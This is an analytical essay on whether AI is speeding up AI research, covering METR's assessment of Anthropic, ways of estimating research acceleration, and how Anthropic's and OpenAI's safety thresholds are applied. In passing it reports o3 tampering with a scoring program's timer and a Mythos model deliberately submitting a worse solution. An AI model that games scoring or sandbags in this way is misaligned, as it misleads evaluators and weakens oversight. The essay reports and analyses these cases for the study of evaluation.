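The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8. It covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and METR's choices in the analysis matter at least as much. Under other assumptions, such as a different distribution of task difficulty, the estimate falls between 1.1 and 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

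Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them. They drew on both the index and the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Without the redacted evidence, a reader has good reason to believe that progress has sped up, but little reason to prefer an estimate of 2 times to one of 1.5 times.

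#### How much of the increase comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase by October 2026. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. The 80% is a subjective guess, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure.

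The interviews contain mixed evidence on how much AI contributed to the speed-up. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

Cotra (2026), who did not take part in her METR colleagues' assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much more productive researchers would have to be for AI to double the pace of progress. Progress comes from larger training runs and better algorithms, and AI has sped up only the improvement in algorithms. Suppose that, of every 100 units of progress, larger training runs used to supply 40 and better algorithms 60. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, doubling the total to 200 requires 160 units from algorithms, so they must improve about 2.7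 times as fast.

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has become more productive, the pace of progress rises with the square root of labour productivity, so a 2.7-fold increase in pace requires labour to become 2.7² ≈ 7 times as productive. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times, but she suspects the true figure is now about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

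By the same arithmetic, a modest uplift speeds up a lab's progress only slightly. The researcher at the start of this section, whose model passed 80% of the tests, got 1.25 times as much done. If every researcher at the lab got the same uplift, algorithms would improve √1.25 = 1.12 times as fast, and the lab's overall progress would be 7% faster.

Cotra notes that her estimate of 10 is close to that of Anthropic's staff, who in informal Slack polls put their own speed-up from the best internal model at about 12 times on average. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, and the agreement is not very reassuring, because both numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

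Cotra's figure also seems to conflict with Kwa's estimate of about 2.5 from a few months earlier. Kwa counted only coding, and AI may now be helping with much more than that. The AI models have also improved since then. If these differences don't explain the gap, either the economic models are wrong or METR gives AI too much of the credit.

### Other explanations for the faster pace

A single large improvement can look like lasting acceleration. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year, and one year a company also introduces a much larger kind of model that adds 10 points. The index rises 25 points that year, 1.67 times the usual amount, but only 15 the next year because the underlying pace has not changed.

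Something like this may have happened when Anthropic introduced its large Mythos models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that from the public models alone one could argue for a jump at Mythos and no other change. That is hard to defend once the unreleased models are included, because the index keeps rising quickly after the jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a more moderate account, with a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one, also fits quite well.

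The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that Anthropic's models may have begun to improve faster because of a change in training rather than help from AI. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models did not show a similar change until late 2025, perhaps because the same method reached Anthropic a year later.

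This is a serious alternative, particularly for the start of the acceleration, in which METR also thinks factors other than AI were important. If a new training method caused the change, progress should continue at its new, steady rate, whereas if AI's help caused it, the pace should keep increasing as the models get better at research, unless bottlenecks or harder problems cancel the gain. A year of data from a noisy index is too little to tell which explanation is right, and Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for favouring AI's help.

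The cause of the faster pace also affects what the assessment shows about bottlenecks. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra labour could hardly have doubled progress if a shortage of computing power strictly limited research, since computing power has not grown faster than before. On this view, the strictest bottleneck theories are wrong, but computing power may still become the limit later. This argument depends on AI's labour having caused the faster pace. If the faster pace came mostly from a better training method, it is poor evidence of how much more a lab can achieve with extra labour alone.

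*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That conclusion also rests partly on details readers can't see.

#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying that the details could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose where redactions affected its conclusions, and it published a table of what it had seen but could not describe. The missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that readers therefore have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

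METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. METR deserves credit for these disclosures, but they can't replace evidence that other people could analyse themselves.

### Why a benchmark index cannot validate benchmarks

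METR's assessment is the best public evidence that a leading lab is speeding up. It doesn't show that good scores on research tests lead to faster research, even though Anthropic's progress accelerated after its models did well on such tests. METR measured the acceleration with an index of benchmarks, which can't be used to test whether benchmarks track research.

Suppose a lab's models start improving twice as fast at tasks a program can score. An index made entirely of such tasks would rise twice as fast whether or not the models had also sped up at everything else, so the lab needs a measure from outside the index to tell whether they had. Epoch AI's analysis of faster AI progress relies mainly on programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify.

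A general index can also miss improvements that matter for research. Anthropic's August risk report described an unreleased model called Model 2. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it was only 1.5 points ahead on AECI, about a month of progress, but scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and left out some general skills. If so, it is a real case of a model that looks ordinary in a general ranking but stands out on tests of the job. There is still no evidence that Model 2 sped up Anthropic's research more than Mythos 5 did.

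People who follow test scores closely did not foresee the doubling. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. They had the scores but no reliable way to convert them into a rate of progress.

### What a useful proxy needs

A proxy is something a lab can measure in place of what it cares about, here the speed of research. The evidence so far suggests what a good one would look like:

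- It counts only work that people accept. METR's 2025 agent usually passed the test cases and almost never passed the review.
- It subtracts the time that people spend instructing, correcting and checking the model. OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays leave this time out, and its count of interventions doesn't measure it.
- It covers the slow parts of research. When coding is half the work, going from 8 times to 80 times human speed saves a researcher very little.
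- It measures the value of the work, not the amount. Anthropic's eightfold rise in code may correspond to an uplift of 2 or of 3, depending on how much of the code was worth writing.
- It gives a result before the lab has already sped up. METR (2026) pointed out in July that acceleration is a lagging measure, because it appears only once a lab has built the better models.
- Someone has checked it against an outcome that isn't another benchmark, which AECI can't provide.
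- Outsiders can see enough of the evidence to disagree with the conclusion. Anthropic's redactions prevented this, even though METR's own access was unusually good.

No existing measure meets all of these conditions. Time horizons and scores on research tasks are available early but don't count the time people spend. METR's assessment comes closer to measuring the outcome, but it is available only late, and most of its evidence isn't public.

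A lab could run a much better check using the models it already releases internally. Before each release, it would record the model's test scores and predict how much the model will speed up research. It would then give the model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams a few weeks before the others, and measure how long each team takes to get from an idea to a result that reviewers accept. Few researchers would object to using the previous model a little longer, whereas the developers in METR's study did not want to work without any AI. Teams share chips and ideas, so the comparison would miss some effects on the lab as a whole. But with a new model every two or three months, the lab could compare predicted and measured speed-ups four to six times a year.

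## Deciding whether a model has reached the target

Companies already have to decide whether their models can automate research, although nobody has a reliable way to convert test scores into research speed. OpenAI has set dates for reaching stages of automation, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have safety rules for models that can speed up AI development. In each case someone has to decide from the evidence whether a model has reached the target, and tests of research tasks are much better at supporting the conclusion that it hasn't than the conclusion that it has.

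### Why failing is stronger evidence than passing

Suppose a lab tests its models on fixing ordinary bugs in training code. A model that could do all of a researcher's work would find this easy, so one that keeps failing almost certainly can't automate research. A model that passes might still be unable to choose a project or make sense of a surprising result, because the test requires neither.

To put numbers on this, suppose that models able to automate research would pass the test 99% of the time and other models 40% of the time. If the lab starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that its new model can automate research, Bayes' rule gives the chance after a pass as

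0.10 × 0.99 / (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.40) = 22%

and after a failure as

0.10 × 0.01 / (0.10 × 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.2%

A failure nearly settles the question, while a pass leaves it wide open.

A few generations later, models that can't automate research may pass the same test 98% of the time. A pass then leaves the lab's estimate of the chance that the model can automate research at 10%, and a failure, which is probably a fluke, only lowers it to about 5%. Saturation of this kind removes the lab's best reason for being confident that a model can't automate research, but it doesn't show that the model can.

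Harder tests restore that evidence for a while, but they take time to build. When Mythos Preview came out, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite would have taken a person 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder, an AI news site.

A failure is also good evidence only if the model had a fair chance to succeed. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or giving it several attempts, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. A failure can also be meaningless if the model deliberately submits a worse solution, as a Mythos model once did.

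### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set a goal of having one by September 2026, and on 6 September it announced that it had met it by its own measurements.

The claim that a model can work as a research intern is much weaker than the claim that it can automate research, since people still choose what to study and what to scale up. A system can be an excellent intern without being able to make those choices, so tests of well-defined tasks are the right kind of evidence for the first claim.

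But the announcement doesn't specify how often an intern has to succeed, or how much help it may get. Suppose an agent finishes 60 of 100 tasks that would each take a person several days, and people step in during 40 of those 60. Its success rate is 60% if help is allowed and 20% if it isn't. This matters because OpenAI's agents still often need help with longer tasks. OpenAI's claim is plausible if "under human direction" includes regular corrections, but there is no stated pass mark for outsiders to check it against.

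*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the next goal, the automated AI researcher planned for March 2028, as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. If so, OpenAI can't test it just by giving it longer versions of the intern's tasks, because somebody has already chosen the research question in those.

#### Self-improvement as a safety category

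OpenAI also has a safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, which tracks AI self-improvement separately from cybersecurity and from biological and chemical capability. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reported that neither model had reached the "High" level in any of the three categories.

In April 2025, METR estimated that o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, so it was clearly not ready to carry out research projects lasting weeks. The tests still needed careful scoring. On one RE-Bench task, o3 tampered with the scoring program in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by changing the timer so that its code appeared to run implausibly fast. METR gave successful hacks a score of zero. A tester who trusted the timer would have greatly overestimated the model's skill.

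OpenAI didn't rate the research intern in this category in its September announcement, so the public learned that the company had reached its goal but not how close it was to its safety threshold. A company also has a motive to announce goals early and thresholds late, even if everyone involved is trying to be honest, because reaching a goal brings prestige while reaching a safety threshold can restrict its work. In August, for example, OpenAI restricted where the Astra model could run after preliminary evidence that it might have "critical" cyber capabilities. In the following week, the chips allotted to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59%, although other models took up most of the freed capacity.

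### What Anthropic's threshold requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for automated research that the company considers met in either of two cases:

- Its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- AI progress has accelerated dramatically, for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

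For the second case, Anthropic must "observe or expect" that its models' overall capabilities will improve at double the earlier rate, measured against both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration.

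Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. The policy gives the example of a company that normally triples both its training compute and its algorithmic efficiency each year, making its training 3 × 3 = 9 times as effective. At double the rate, training would become 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective in a year. If compute still only tripled, algorithmic efficiency would have to increase 27-fold, which is three years of algorithmic progress at the old rate.

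Anthropic has had to clarify this definition twice. The February 2026 version did not make clear whether the doubling referred to AI progress or to researchers' productivity, which can double without doubling progress. In April the company said it meant progress. In July it addressed a case in which good ideas have become so scarce that progress would have slowed to half its old rate, but AI help restores the old rate. AI has then made research twice as fast as it would otherwise be, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold met, because progress might continue at the old rate without accelerating. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

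To rule out full replacement, a lab only needs to find one essential task that its models can't do. But this doesn't rule out dramatic acceleration, because people can keep doing that task while models speed up everything else.

### From a test suite to a staff survey

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. The threshold at the time was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 lacked this ability, but wrote that ruling it out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like.

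Mythos Preview then outperformed the best human results on every task in the suite, according to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the model's system card. One task is to speed up a small program for AI chips, and Mythos Preview's best version of the program ran 399 times as fast as the starting code. The older Opus 4.5 had reached 252 times and Opus 4.6 had reached 190, so this score had not risen steadily with each new model even before the suite was saturated.

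Anthropic still concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. It thought the model could not replace its researchers, especially senior ones, and that human research had caused capabilities to rise faster than the earlier trend. This may well have been right, since passing such tests is weak evidence that a model can fully automate research. But the test suite could no longer support that conclusion, which now depended on people's judgment of the model and of what had caused the progress.

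For Opus 4.6, that judgment had come mainly from a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could directly replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could.

#### METR's review of the survey

METR did not find this evidence persuasive, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows how a survey can produce a reassuring result that has little support.

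The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 30% chance that the model met the threshold, Anthropic would still have reported that none of them believed it did. A 30% chance would hardly reassure a company trying to show that a risk is very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people give any percentage.

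Five of the 16 had initially chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question afterwards, so METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

Checking only the alarming answers can bias a survey even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose three people overrate the model because they misread the question, and three others underrate it for the same reason. If the company contacts only those who gave high answers, it corrects the first three mistakes and leaves the other three. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed people hard to change their answers, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

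The survey's wording may have made the problem worse. The survey opened with a statement to employees that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and the table with the key question had a label about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

METR also thought that Anthropic had ruled out too little, because progress could accelerate enormously even if people still chose the overall direction of research.

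METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. Evidence from public use isn't available before a release, or at all for a model that a company uses only internally.

#### METR's review of the August report

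By August, Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer showed improvements between models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The main question had become whether the company's research had doubled in speed. Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

Brinsa reports that the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

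This is a fair criticism, because nobody can measure research progress accurately enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.3, for instance, there would be a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic's belief that the estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, but not nearly enough to rule out a doubling.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". Both can be true because the threshold is meant to give warning before the worst risks arrive.

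### Anthropic's announcement in November

In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's published assessment of the company's acceleration and from the wording of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed it.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a revised filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). One day earlier, the company had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, although it was uncertain.

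Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. The policy's words "observe or expect" allow the company to act on a forecast, which is sensible for an early warning because acceleration itself shows up late. But outsiders can't check a forecast by running a test, and the redactions in METR's assessment left them little other evidence.

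Anthropic's decision is therefore good evidence that the company takes further acceleration seriously, but weak evidence that any existing model can automate research. Companies usually have a motive to declare a threshold late, but it is unclear how much that motive applied here, because investors may regard faster progress as good news.

#### What happens once the threshold is met

Meeting the threshold does not automatically stop development. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, which include ambitious research on security, comprehensive logs of critical AI development work, and systematic checks of its models' behaviour. The company promises to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equally capable model.

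How much evidence a company should demand depends on these consequences. If missing a real case would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act once it thinks the chance that the model has reached the target is above 10%, since 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10. Better logs and stronger security are useful even if the alarm is false, so the company can reasonably introduce them based on a forecast. A long pause would do much more harm if the alarm were false, so it would normally require stronger evidence, unless the danger were also much greater.

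### Why research skill needs its own threshold

A safety rule based on general ability could miss the model that matters most for AI progress. Anthropic's policy focuses on AI research partly because this work probably suits current models' strengths, and partly because faster AI research could make every other dangerous capability arrive sooner. For example, a model could help a lab build another with extensive knowledge of biology, even if the first had none.

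Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 shows how this could happen. It stood out on the test of substituting for researchers, but its lead on the company's general index was too small to trigger a rule requiring a new safety review after every five points. Mowshowitz adds that the company kept the model for internal use, so a rule that applied only to public releases would not have covered it either.

The timing of reviews can create the same gap. In 2024 Anthropic decided to do a comprehensive assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold or six months of improvements from later training had accumulated. A lab could train an existing model to specialise in research using far less than four times the compute, then use it for months before the next assessment.

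A narrow model counts toward a threshold based on overall progress only through its effect on later models, which may take months to appear. Tests of research tasks can give an earlier warning, even though a high score doesn't establish that progress will double.

### Fixed thresholds or overall judgment

With a fixed threshold, a company decides in advance which score will trigger which precautions. Mowshowitz defends such commitments because he expects companies rushing to release a model to find reasons why crossing a threshold shouldn't count. He would let a company relax a rule that turned out to be badly designed, but he would require strong evidence, especially when a model is about to break the rule.

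Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons shows why this worries him. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who wanted to make such weapons, but now covers only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in August that its models might give relevant groups significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, as Anthropic argues, but it also meant Anthropic didn't have to declare that its models had crossed the threshold.

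The best argument for judgment is that fixed tests become outdated. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required stronger protections once a model reached a specified level of ability to replicate and adapt on its own. A year later the company decided that this level was too low to justify those protections. It stopped relying on tests chosen in advance because they might miss new risks or trigger protections too early, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one.

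The saturated research suite supports the same argument. If Anthropic had promised to declare research automated once a model outperformed the best people on every task in the suite, it would have had to do so for Mythos Preview, even though people still did much of the work that the suite left out. A fixed pass mark also gives a company a reason to train specifically for the tests, or to stop training just below the mark.

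Judgment can take account of all this, but outsiders have difficulty verifying it. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request an external review but had not done so for the August report. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September and asked whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research, but it did not aim to verify compliance with any threshold in the company's policies.

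The two approaches work better together. A lab could set a score that triggers an investigation and leave the final verdict to judgment. Anthropic did something similar in 2024 when it turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a checkpoint that required more testing, and its current policy allows earlier, easier-to-measure thresholds with lighter requirements. For example, a lab could commit that whenever a model passes 80% of its research tests, outside reviewers will get a month of access before most of its staff can use the model. The score would only have to show that the lab could no longer rule out automation, which a test can do much more reliably than show that automation has arrived.
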